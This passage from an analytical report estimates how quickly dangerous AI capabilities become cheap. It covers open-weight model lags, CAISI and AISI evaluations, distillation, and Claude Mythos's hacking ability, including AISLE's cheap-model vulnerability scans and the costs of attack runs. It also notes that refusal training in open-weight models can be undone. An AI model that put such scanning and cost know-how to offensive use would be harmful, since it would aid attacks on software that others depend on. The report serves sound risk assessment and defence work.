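TRM, which can only do these puzzles, loses only slightly more than GPT-5.2 Pro. HRM loses more, but its 2% is about two puzzles out of 120. ARC Prize also trained a separate TRM for each version, so the table shows how well the method carries over, not how well one trained model does. A test that uses the same kind of grids can't show that a system is unable to do anything else.

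Benchmark B should therefore have a different format and different authors, but still test the ability the analyst cares about. The reference model also needs to score well above zero on it. ARC-AGI-3 was not useful for comparing models in spring 2026 because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 both scored under 1%.

Requiring a model to pass many tests introduces an error in the other direction, because it rejects good models and so overstates the price. A cheap model equal in ability to the reference has an even chance of scoring higher on any one test. If the errors are independent, it has only a 6% chance of matching or beating the reference on all of four tests. Allowing a margin of about two standard errors on each test, or comparing average results, avoids most of this error.

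A high N also doesn't show that a model's score is false. BDH-CQ, for example, does solve the puzzles. Only new questions of the same kind can show whether a model has a real but narrow skill or one that works only on the test's own questions.

### When the specialised price is the right one

A specialised system saves money for someone who needs only the narrow task. A business that had to solve thousands of grid puzzles a day, and could tolerate many failures, would be right to use BDH-CQ instead of Luna. An attacker whose plan depends on a single narrow skill could save money in the same way, so a planner who excluded specialised systems would expect that skill to spread later than it would.

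Chollet and colleagues name two conditions under which current AI systems can reliably automate a task: the training data cover the subject well enough, and the task provides feedback on whether an answer is right. A dangerous capability that meets both conditions and always takes much the same form is a good candidate for a small specialised model. Breaking into one common type of software may qualify, since public code provides examples and the attacker can see whether an attempt worked. A whole biological attack probably would not, because it combines many skills with physical work that gives slow and unclear feedback, although single steps within it might still qualify.

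Specialised systems are also harder to control, because they can be small enough for anyone to run without buying access from a company. CompressARC, a model with 76,000 parameters, solved 20% of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles on a gaming graphics card, taking about 20 minutes per puzzle.

But their price has to include the cost of building them. If development and training cost F, each use costs c and the system performs n tasks, the price per task is F/n + c. A training run like TRM's, at about $600, adds $1.50 per puzzle if the system is used on 400 puzzles and $60 if it is used on ten. These figures exclude the researchers' time and the years of public work on ARC puzzles that supplied the training data. An attacker with a new and narrow goal might have to pay for much of that work, unless someone else had already built and published the system.

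## Open-weight models: the measured lag on public and on held-out tests

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once its developer has published them. The date when a downloadable model first matches a dangerous closed one therefore matters more for proliferation than any posted price. The largest open-weight models still need expensive data-centre chips to run, however.

The lag is the time since the closed model's release. In its analysis *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute treats this lag as time for defenders to prepare. It also warns that users can often undo the training that makes an open-weight model refuse harmful requests.

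### Models that run on a gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far models that run on a single gaming graphics card trail the best models of any kind. Nvidia's RTX 5090, which cost under $2,500, could run models with up to about 40 billion parameters. According to a copy of the analysis on Longterm Wiki, the best of these matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI measured this with GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro, the Artificial Analysis index and Chatbot Arena ratings. In its summary of the year, Epoch AI concluded that any frontier capability would probably be widely available, without restrictions, in less than a year.

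The four measures don't support such a broad conclusion. Two are public multiple-choice tests, and the Arena measures what voters like. Epoch AI also warned that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in real use may be longer.

The ECI, which combines many more tests, suggests a longer lag for at least one such model. According to Epoch AI, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B, which is within the 40-billion-parameter limit, scored 142.4 in April 2026. The first closed model to score that high was OpenAI's o1, over 15 months earlier. Another small model may have outscored Gemma that month, which would make the lag shorter.

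### Open-weight models of any size

Larger open-weight models are closer to the frontier. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated their average lag at three months, or about 7 ECI points. Its update for January to May 2026 estimated the lag at four months, or 8 points, with a 90% interval of 7 to 11 points. Epoch AI describes this gap as similar to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

To measure the lag in months, the analysts took the best open-weight model available on each day and looked for the most recent date when the best model overall was not significantly better. They recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark scores, and counted the open model as having plausibly caught up with an older closed model if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule is lenient because a model that is probably somewhat worse can still count as a match. When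 they required the open model to have the higher central estimate, the average lag rose from four months to six.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true lag may be longer. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because they are tuned to public ones. Leading companies also don't always release their best models, and unreleased models cannot count towards the frontier.

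Narrower tests later in the year showed longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on a visual reasoning test that uses 60 photos of IKEA furniture during assembly, and one of six to seven months in cyber skill.

### Converting a score gap into months

If the best closed models improve at a steady rate, a gap in points converts into a lag as follows:

lag in months = 12 × gap in points / yearly rise of the closed frontier in points.

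The ECI frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the earlier models without reasoning. The table applies both rates, and a hypothetical faster one, to the 8-point gap.

| Yearly rise of the closed frontier | Lag for a gap of 8 points |
|---|---|
| 6 points | 16 months |
| 14 points | 6.9 months |
| 20 points | 4.8 months |

The lag in months can therefore shrink even if open models come no closer in ability, because a faster frontier takes less time to advance by the same amount. At 14 points a year, the formula gives a lag closer to the six months from Epoch AI's stricter rule than to its headline figure of four months.

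The formula also estimates only how long ago closed models were at the level open models have now reached. To forecast when open models will reach today's frontier, a planner has to divide the gap by open models' rate of improvement, which can change sharply with a single release.

The best open-weight score rose from 139.7 for DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 to 152.0 for GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in June 2026, or 8.8 points a year. Claude Fable 5, then the best closed model, scored 10.5 points higher. At that rate, open models would match its score after 14 months, in August 2027. In July 2026, Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, which scored 157.3 and whose weights were due for release within days. Kimi K3 cut the gap to 5.2 points and raised the average rate since R1 to 11.9 points a year. At the new rate, open models would close the remaining gap in about five months, in December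 2026.

### Tests by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, has tested several Chinese open-weight models. Its evaluations include some tests that developers cannot download.

| Models and date of report | Capability tests | Held-out tests | Lag or score gap | Cost comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1, September 2025 | 13 | not specified | best US model solved over 20% more software and cyber tasks | a similar US model cost 35% less on average |
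| Kimi K2 Thinking, December 2025 | 8 | none | below GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on software and most cyber tasks | none |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, May 2026 | 9 | 2 | about 8 months | cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on 5 of 7 tests |
| GLM-5.2, July 2026 | 9 | 1 | level with a model 6 months older | none |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | cyber only | some | no overall lag | none |

The first evaluation used 19 benchmarks, including tests of security and censorship. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* says some were private tests CAISI built with universities and other federal agencies.

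An open model can trail by very different amounts even on public tests. CAISI found Kimi K2 Thinking within a point of GPT-5 on MMLU-Pro, at 89.3% against 89.8%, and slightly ahead on problems from the Stanford Math Tournament. But on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, it scored 40.0% and GPT-5 scored 73.5%.

The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro has the most held-out material. Its two held-out tests are the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles and PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. In PortBench, a model must rewrite a command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests then check the result.

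In DeepSeek's own results, V4 Pro was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both about two months older. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months older. The table compares V4 Pro with Opus 4.6 on all nine tests. The last column gives Opus 4.6's lead on the logit scale, and a negative value means V4 Pro was ahead.

| Test | Public or held out | Opus 4.6 | V4 Pro | Lead of Opus 4.6, in logits |
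|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | held out | 63% | 46% | 0.69 |
| PortBench | held out | 60% | 44% | 0.65 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | public | 46% | 32% | 0.59 |
| SWE-bench Verified | public | 79% | 74% | 0.28 |
| GPQA Diamond | public | 91% | 90% | 0.12 |
| FrontierScience | public | 72% | 74% | −0.10 |
| PUMaC 2024 (maths) | public | 95% | 96% | −0.23 |
| SMT 2025 (maths) | public | 94% | 96% | −0.43 |
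| OTIS-AIME 2025 (maths) | public | 92% | 97% | −1.03 |

Opus 4.6 had its largest leads on the two held-out tests, as we would expect if DeepSeek had tuned V4 Pro to public benchmarks. But its lead on the public hacking challenges was almost as large. The held-out tests also ask for a working program or the rule behind an unfamiliar puzzle, while most of the others ask exam questions. The larger leads could therefore come from the tests being hidden or from the kind of task. To separate these explanations, CAISI would need public and hidden versions of the same test, as Zhang and colleagues had for primary-school maths.

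The maths tests add little evidence because both models score close to the maximum, where one or two of OTIS-AIME's 30 problems make a large difference in logits.

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which were released two months and under three weeks earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released the previous December. On PortBench, the only held-out test among the assessment's nine, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Opus 4.8 scored 60.7%. GLM-5.2 also trailed Opus 4.8 on the public SWE-bench Verified, by 75.3% to 87.1%, so Z.ai's claim doesn't hold up well on either test. UK AISI / CAISI's later assessment of Kimi K3 (2026) covered only cyber skill.

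### What the cost comparisons measure

In 2025 CAISI found that the best DeepSeek model was more expensive than a comparable US model. In 2026 it found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on most tests, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

The 2026 figures count only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out the cost of failed attempts, which the cost-of-pass measure would include. CAISI chose the US model by excluding any that did significantly worse than V4 Pro on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. That method is sensible for a buyer looking for the cheapest alternative, but it excludes expensive flagship models.

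AISI compared V4 Pro with a flagship model, Claude Opus 4.5, on cyber tasks that both models solved every time. V4 Pro cost $0.28 a task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. AISI's and CAISI's comparisons can both be correct, but only CAISI's comes close to measuring what else a buyer could get for the same money.

### Objections to the tests and the tester

CAISI's overall figure depends on how it weights the tests. It combines them using a simpler version of the ECI's formula, in which tasks differ in difficulty but have the same slope. It gives equal weight to each of five subject areas. ARC-AGI-2 is the only abstract-reasoning test of the nine, and the hacking challenges are the only cyber test. If these nine tests alone determine V4 Pro's overall score, the three on which it trails Opus 4.6 most carry half the weight. Weighting all nine equally would reduce their share to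 a third and probably shorten the lag.

CAISI says it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, so it didn't choose tests to make DeepSeek look weak. However, one of its charts shows only benchmarks on which V4 Pro trails, beside a chart of the tests DeepSeek chose. The first chart illustrates the disagreement, but its benchmarks are not a fair sample of V4 Pro's abilities.

CAISI's independence is also open to question, because the Commerce Department, which runs it, has a political interest in the outcome. When the department published the first DeepSeek evaluation, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the report showed that "American AI dominates". Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to Lutnick about CAISI's rapid changes of leadership and cited press reports that officials had blocked publication of some of its assessments. If officials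 choose which assessments to release, the published lags may not be typical, even if each one is accurate. Khanna is a political opponent of the administration, and his letter doesn't give the findings of the unpublished assessments.

Some of CAISI's work is easier to check. For V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, it ran the downloaded weights on servers it rented and reproduced the developers' scores on GPQA Diamond, so a faulty set-up is unlikely to explain the low results. Outsiders cannot repeat PortBench while it remains private, but other groups have measured the same models in different ways.

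The Artificial Analysis index gives a shorter lag for GLM-5.2 than CAISI does. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses that index to match GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.4, which was released 3.4 months earlier. The ECI row below, calculated from Epoch AI's data, gives the time since the first closed model with at least the same score.

| Source of the estimate | Lag of DeepSeek V4 Pro | Lag of GLM-5.2 |
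|---|---|---|
| The developer's own tests | about 2 months | under 2 months (coding) |
| Artificial Analysis index | not available | 3.4 months |
| ECI | 8.5 months | 7 months |
| CAISI | about 8 months | about 6 months |

The ECI and CAISI figures agree closely, although CAISI used held-out tests and has a political interest that Epoch AI does not share. On AISI's separate cyber tests, both models were roughly four to seven months behind. The agreement is good evidence that CAISI did not greatly exaggerate these two lags.

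Epoch AI's average lag of four months is half of CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro. That average follows whichever open-weight model is best on each day, which by late April was Kimi K2.6, not V4 Pro. It also uses the lenient rule for deciding when a model has caught up. Most of the difference therefore seems to come from the choice of model and the counting rule, and less from held-out tests. The clearest outliers in the table are the developers' own results.

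### Distillation

Distillation, which makes models cheaper to use, also helps rival developers catch up. A rival collects answers from a stronger model (the teacher), along with its reasoning if the seller reveals it, and trains its own model (the student) to produce the same text. The student learns from worked solutions without the long training the teacher needed to find them.

Training a student model on a teacher model's outputs can raise test scores more than general ability. The student learns to imitate the teacher on the kinds of prompts the developer chose, so prompts that resemble exam questions will mostly improve exam results. A written solution to a maths problem shows nearly everything the student needs, but a recording of a long software task shows only the situations the teacher encountered, and the student's mistakes may lead it into others. A teacher that has memorised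 test answers can also pass them on, even if the student's developer has removed those tests from its own data.

CAISI's results fit this account, with open models near the top in maths and science but well behind on long tasks. Heavy training on public tests, without a teacher model, could also produce these results. The Decoder suggested that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 was much weaker than leading US models at developing software exploits, but test scores alone can't show how Moonshot trained it.

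Coding may be an exception. Interconnects predicts that open models will stay close behind in coding because developers can train on public code and check results automatically. The PortBench results are a reason not to rely on this prediction, since V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 both scored under 45% while GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

The student's price leaves out the cost of creating the teacher. Suppose a developer buys two million of the teacher's answers, each 5,000 tokens long, at $25 per million tokens. The answers cost $250,000, while the teacher may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. If using the teacher costs $10 a task and using the student later costs 50 cents for the same task, the price has fallen 20-fold for users. But a group without access to the teacher might not have been able to build the student.

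How fast the price falls therefore depends partly on what the leading companies choose to sell. A company that keeps its strongest model private, or sells it only to approved customers, makes the model's answers much harder to collect. Forecasting from past lags means assuming that rivals will have as much access to the best models as they had before.

### Training the capability again

A group that cannot get suitable weights or buy access may still be able to train its own model. Epoch AI estimates that reaching the same capability takes about one-sixth as much training computation each year. Its *Trends in AI* also estimates that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, so the computing cost of training to a fixed level would fall by a factor of about 9 each year (6 × 1.49).

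The threshold method gives faster rates when applied to training computation. For each score on the Artificial Analysis index, it tracks the smallest training run that has reached that score and fits a line to the logarithm of the run's size. For models released between 2023 and 2025, the computation needed fell 16x a year at the median score level and nearly 60x a year in an average weighted toward levels with better data. Rates for single levels ranged from about 2x to 30,000x a year. A more cautious overall estimate, which also accounts for slower trends in earlier research, is about 20x a year, with an 80% range of 2x to 200x.

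The result depends on how efficiently the first model at each level was trained. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used 5 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train Grok 4, released in July 2025, but labels this figure speculative. Kimi K2.5 passed Grok 4's ECI score less than seven months later with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, 86 times fewer. If xAI used far more computation than it needed, much of that reduction reflects Grok 4's inefficient training.

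Starting from GPT-4 gives a much slower rate. OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train it. In August 2025, 29 months after GPT-4's release, the company's open-weight gpt-oss-20b scored well above it after training with 5.5 × 10²³ operations. That is 38 times less training compute, a reduction of at least 4.6x a year, since a smaller training run might have been enough to match GPT-4.

But inefficient first models don't fully explain the faster estimate. Excluding Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which critics considered especially wasteful, lowers the weighted average from 57x to 44x and leaves the median at 16x.

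Other objections are harder to settle, and all of them would mean that the measured fall overstates what an independent group could do. Tuning to benchmarks and leaked test questions have probably inflated the scores of later models more than those of earlier ones. Reasoning models shift some computation from training to use. The estimates mostly count only the first and largest stage of training, and they leave out the computation that produced any teacher model.

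The training computation needed for a given capability falls a hundredfold in about 2.6 years at 6x a year, 1.7 years at 16x and 1.1 years at 60x. If no company sells or publishes a model with the capability, a new group has no teacher model to learn from, and the faster rates probably underestimate how long the group will take to reach it.

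## Claude Mythos and small models: pricing a dangerous cyber skill

In April 2026 Anthropic kept a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, off general sale because it was so good at hacking. The model could find vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can use, and write exploits, which are programs that use those flaws. Anthropic said the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

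Anthropic gave the model to selected organisations under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model. Fortune (2026) named Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft among the partners, along with roughly 40 more organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic did not expect a long head start. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, quotes its view that such abilities would soon spread.

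Another closed model came close to Mythos within a month. The UK's AISI tests models on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had finished it in 2 of 10 attempts by the end of April.

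*Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) argues from results like these that withholding one model gives time to repair particular flaws in particular products, but does much less to delay others from gaining the general ability. It was less clear when that ability would be cheap and available to download. AISLE, a company that builds AI systems for finding and repairing vulnerabilities, argued that much of it already was.

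### What AISLE showed the models

For *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, Stanislav Fort, AISLE's founder and chief scientist, isolated the code containing flaws that Anthropic had publicised. In the main test, he gave eight models a single function (a short, self-contained piece of a program) from the operating system FreeBSD. It contained a 17-year-old flaw that Mythos had found and exploited. In the prompt, he explained that the function handled network data, pointed out a value that came from outside, and asked for a security assessment. Each model answered once, without tools or access to the rest of the code.

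All eight models found the flaw. The smallest, gpt-oss-20b, cost $0.11 per million tokens. OpenAI had released it eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the model cannot have memorised Anthropic's account of the flaw. If recognising the flaw in this setting counts as Mythos's ability, that ability was cheap before Mythos appeared.

The models differed sharply on a subtler, 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD. Only gpt-oss-120b worked out the full chain of reasoning. Kimi K2 got part of the way, and Qwen3 32B, which had assessed the FreeBSD flaw correctly, rated the code as sound. Some prompts also hinted at the kind of behaviour to look for. Fort accepts that the results are an upper bound on what these models would find in an unaided search.

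Fort also gave more than 25 models a piece of harmless code that looks vulnerable, and several small models beat larger ones. This result is weaker evidence, because the code comes from a well-known public benchmark that Fort thinks is almost certainly in the training data of large models. The test also dates from May 2025, and some newer Claude models pass it.

### The same function after the repair

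After Fort published the results, a critic, Chase Brower, gave gpt-oss-20b the repaired version of the FreeBSD function. The model still reported a vulnerability. Fort then tested models on both versions, usually three times per model.

| Model | Flawed version: found the flaw | Repaired version: called it safe |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
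| gpt-oss-20b | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 2 of 2 | 0 of 1 |

Together, the models found the flaw in all 20 runs on the flawed version and raised a false alarm in 13 of 19 runs on the repaired one. A program that labeled every function vulnerable would also have scored 20 out of 20 on the flawed version, so the original result is little evidence of how well most of these models can tell vulnerable code from safe code. The false-alarm rate is probably lower on ordinary code, because the repaired function is unusually hard to judge: it differs from the flawed one only by an added check.

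Fort called Brower's test very fair and said the errors show why the system around a model matters more than the model, since later stages can filter out false alarms. AISLE's business is building such systems, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but it also published software that lets others check the claim.

### Scanning every file

Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that examines a whole codebase one file at a time. The scanner has a cheap model write a short briefing on each file, then sends a second request to find flaws and runs several rounds of sceptical review to filter out false alarms. The model can search the rest of the code for a word or phrase but cannot run anything.

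Fort first tested the scanner on the complete 1,653-line file that contained the FreeBSD flaw. Six models had three attempts each and found the flaw in 13 of 18 runs. They wrongly reported it in 1 of 18 runs on the repaired file. The test answers part of the objection, because nobody showed the models which function to examine. But the second figure counts only false reports of this flaw, so a model could have raised any number of other false alarms in the same file and still passed.

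The scanner then used GPT-5.4 nano, OpenAI's smallest and cheapest model at the time, to check about 35,000 files in the kernel, or core, of the FreeBSD operating system. Hundreds of findings passed the automatic review. Fort ranked them by confidence and checked the top 30 to 40 with help from coding assistants. Some were real, and a FreeBSD maintainer confirmed one publicly. Another, a memory error about 26 years old, was still under investigation when Fort wrote. Computing for the FreeBSD and OpenBSD scans and all the model comparisons cost under $100 in total.

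So cheap models can find some real, previously unreported flaws in a large codebase. Fort doesn't say what share of the 30 to 40 were real, and nobody checked most of the remaining hundreds. The simple scanner also reliably detected only a handful of the 15 vulnerabilities that AISLE had earlier found in the encryption library OpenSSL with its full system.

Fort estimates that gpt-oss-120b is about 600 times cheaper per token than Mythos, using a guess at Mythos's token price. This figure doesn't compare what the two models cost to do the same job.

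Neither experiment tested exploitation. Fort asked the models how an attacker might use the FreeBSD flaw, and several gave plausible answers. None found Mythos's way around the main practical obstacle, and AISLE didn't run the alternatives the models proposed. Recognising a flaw in a supplied passage of code, finding it in a whole codebase without too many false alarms, and proving that an attacker can exploit it are different skills, and each has its own price.

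### What a false alarm costs

Suppose a model scans a program's 10,000 files for one cent each, or $100 in total. If it raises false alarms on 5% of the files, an expert has to check about 500 of them. At $50 each, those checks add $25,000.

To compare models, suppose also that ten of the files contain a real flaw and that every model finds all ten. The expert has to check those ten alarms too, which costs another $500.

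| | Cheap model | Same model after a tenfold price cut | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan, per file | $0.01 | $0.001 | $1 |
| Scan, total | $100 | $10 | $10,000 |
| False alarms | 500 | 500 | 10 |
| Expert checks | $25,500 | $25,500 | $1,000 |
| Total | $25,600 | $25,510 | $11,000 |
| Cost per real flaw | $2,560 | $2,551 | $1,100 |

Human work makes up most of the cost, as it does in reviewing software patches, so a tenfold fall in the price of scanning saves less than 1% of the total. The stronger model costs 100 times as much per file but less than half as much per real flaw. A price trend based on detection alone would greatly exaggerate how fast the whole task is getting cheaper.

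Checking only the 40 most confident alarms, as Fort did, would cut the expert's bill to $2,000 but miss any real flaws lower on the list. Unlike a defender, who wants to find every flaw, an attacker can also stop after finding a usable one.

The price of finding a flaw falls much further if the model can check its own reports. A model that can write a working exploit can show that a flaw is real without an expert, so each check costs some extra tokens instead of $50. Improving a model's ability to write exploits therefore makes finding real flaws cheaper, even if the model is no better at spotting them.

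### A clear gain in exploits and an unclear one in discovery

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June and reached different conclusions about the two skills. For exploitation, it combined about 15 cyber benchmarks into an index like the ECI. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5).

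Some earlier comparisons had found the two models about equal, partly because some used an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and partly because several benchmarks were nearly saturated. Mythos had almost reached the top score on Cybench and CyberGym, for example, and its lead became clear only on newer tests such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym. A planner who had priced "Mythos-level" skill by Mythos's score on a saturated test could have concluded that a much weaker model had already matched Mythos.

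The evidence on discovery was harder to interpret. Across 21 large organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in usage credits at the time, so higher spending could explain much of the increase. Epoch AI knew of no unsaturated public benchmark for finding flaws in source code, so nobody can yet calculate a reliable price trend for that skill.

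The file-transfer software curl was a hard test because its developers had already used several AI scanners on it. Mythos reported five issues, one of which was a real but minor vulnerability. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it had done better than earlier tools. Epoch AI took this as a sign that those tools had already found what Mythos could find. But the earlier tools had not found everything. Fort reports in *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE* that curl later had 12 more confirmed vulnerabilities awaiting publication.

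Epoch AI concluded that Mythos's advantage in finding flaws probably comes from raising fewer false alarms and judging better which flaws are serious. Epoch attributed this partly to the model's skill at writing exploits. In the invented example, that advantage would be worth far more than cheaper tokens.

### Measuring skill by the length of the task

Some researchers measure time horizons instead of a list of separate skills. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. METR measures this for software work.

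Clark (2026), in *Import AI 452*, describes a study by Lyptus Research, an AI safety group, that used 291 tasks and time estimates from ten security professionals. The length of task that the best models completed half the time had doubled every 9.8 months since 2019, and every 5.7 months among models released since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 reached 3.2 hours on this measure. The open-weight model GLM-5 was 5.7 months behind the closed frontier, which at the more recent doubling rate means it could handle tasks about half as long.

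AISI uses its own tasks and a stricter standard of 80% success. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the doubling time since late 2024 was 4.7 months. Three months earlier, AISI had estimated eight months. Leaving out any one model keeps the newer estimate between 4.1 and 5.0 months, so it doesn't depend on a single model the way the 900-fold rate depended on Phi 4.

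Mythos and GPT-5.5 then did so well that the test could barely measure them. The test has only six tasks that take a human eight hours or more. Mythos solved all six on every attempt, and GPT-5.5 solved five every time. AISI therefore could not tell whether the two models marked the start of a faster trend or a single jump.

Open-weight models seem to be further behind on long tasks than on short ones. AISI found that GLM-5.2 performed similarly to a model four months older on separate cyber tasks, but to one almost seven months older on simulated networks. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* (2026), by the security company Irregular, likewise found GLM-5.2 technically comparable to leading closed models on limited tasks, but the model completed none of the long attack scenarios in Irregular's own benchmark. Irregular attributed the gap to difficulty sustaining work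 across many dependent steps. Lags measured on short tasks may therefore be too short to use when planning for a whole attack.

### How the token budget changes the answer

AISI's trend is based on a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable over time but cuts off the longest tasks first. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the estimated length of task that current frontier models can complete from about 2 hours to about 14. The trend over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the higher limit, because newer models made better use of the extra tokens. The 14-hour figure is uncertain because the longest task in the suite took 12 hours when AISI described it in May.

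The Lyptus study found a similar effect. According to The Decoder, increasing the token budget from two million to ten million raised GPT-5.3 Codex's result from 3.1 hours to 10.5 hours.

Many attackers could afford these budgets. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which covers work done with Irregular, reports an average cost of around $10 per run at the 50-million-token limit and a maximum below $60. About 8% of the tasks needed more than 10 million tokens, so a test capped at 10 million would have counted them as beyond the models' ability.

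Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success, which is close to the cost-of-pass measure. At very small budgets this cost is high because almost nothing succeeds. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts that have already gone wrong. The price of a cyber skill should come from the budget where the cost per success is lowest, but a test with one fixed budget may be far from that point.

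Token prices also affect the length of task, because cheaper tokens let an attacker buy a larger token budget with the same money. Raising the budget 20-fold, from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, lengthened the task about sevenfold. If the relation is smooth between those points, a tenfold increase in tokens lengthens it about 4.5-fold. A tenfold fall in token prices would then let an attacker with the same money and the same model attempt tasks about 4.5 times as long.

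Cheap tokens don't help if the model can't finish the task at any budget. AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. GLM-5.2 stalled at around step 11 of 32, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model below the frontier. These results therefore give no price for a complete attack with either open-weight model.

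### Forecasts of when open-weight models would match Mythos

Several sources from 2026 estimated how long others would take to catch up with Mythos, or gave a lag that implies a date. The table counts from 7 April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, unless a source set its own period.

| Basis of the date | Published | Expected match with Mythos |
|---|---|---|
| Lyptus lag of 5.7 months | April | late September 2026 |
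| "Three-to-five-month window" for defenders | May | August to October 2026 |
| AISI lag of 4 to 7 months | July | August to November 2026 |
| Booz Allen: most rival models within six months | August or September | February or March 2027 |
| Epoch AI: 7 months ahead of trend, plus a lag of 6 to 7 months | June and later | May or June 2027 |

Only two of these are forecasts by the sources themselves. *How Claude Mythos And GPT-5.5 Quietly Rewrote The Math On Cyber Defense* quotes the estimate of three to five months, which concerns attackers in general, not just those using open-weight models. Booz Allen, a consultancy that works on cyber defence, tested 18 American and Chinese models. CBINEWS's *最多半年，多款大模型将达到 Mythos 同等的武器化能力* (2026) reports that Mythos scored 80, Grok 4.5 scored 49 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 46. It also reports that Booz Allen expected most of the other models to reach Mythos's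 level within six months, a deadline that has not yet passed.

The other dates only add a measured lag, and AISI warned that its lag does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat a jump as large as Mythos's. The last row allows for the jump. If Mythos arrived seven months before the trend would have produced it, and open-weight models trail the trend by six to seven months, they need 13 or 14 months to match it. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives the six-to-seven-month lag, for the open-weight GLM-5.3. Epoch AI's full interval for the jump is 3 to 13 months, so the date could fall anywhere from January to December 2027.

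The best evidence so far comes from Kimi K3, which came out in July. Moonshot has since released its weights, as TechInformed confirms. UK AISI / CAISI tested the model on a complete attack and on exploit development, in an assessment last updated on 12 August.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones, attempts completed | 1 of 10 | Mythos: 3 of 10 in April, 6 of 10 with a newer version |
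| The Last Ones, average steps | 17 of 32 | Mythos in April: 22; most capable US models: 28.5 |
| ExploitBench, full control of the target program | 0 of 41 | most capable models: 20 of 41 on average |

Ten attempts are too few to distinguish one success from three, so an analyst who defined the capability as finishing The Last Ones at least once could say that an open-weight model had matched the first Mythos result within about four months. The average number of steps suggests that it had not, and the ExploitBench result is clearer evidence. Kimi K3 scored 32% there by earning credit for intermediate stages, but never reached the final one. It had therefore not caught up with Mythos at writing exploits, the skill in which Mythos had stood out most. But none of the periods in the table had ended by 12 August, so this result doesn't prove any of the dates wrong.

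A success rate of one in ten still matters for the price. If each run cost $50, a model with that rate would cost $500 on average per completed attack. A model that succeeded six times in ten would be more expensive only if each run cost over $300. On a real network, though, failed attempts may alert the defenders. The Last Ones has no active defenders, does not penalise actions that would trigger alarms, and starts after the attacker has got in.

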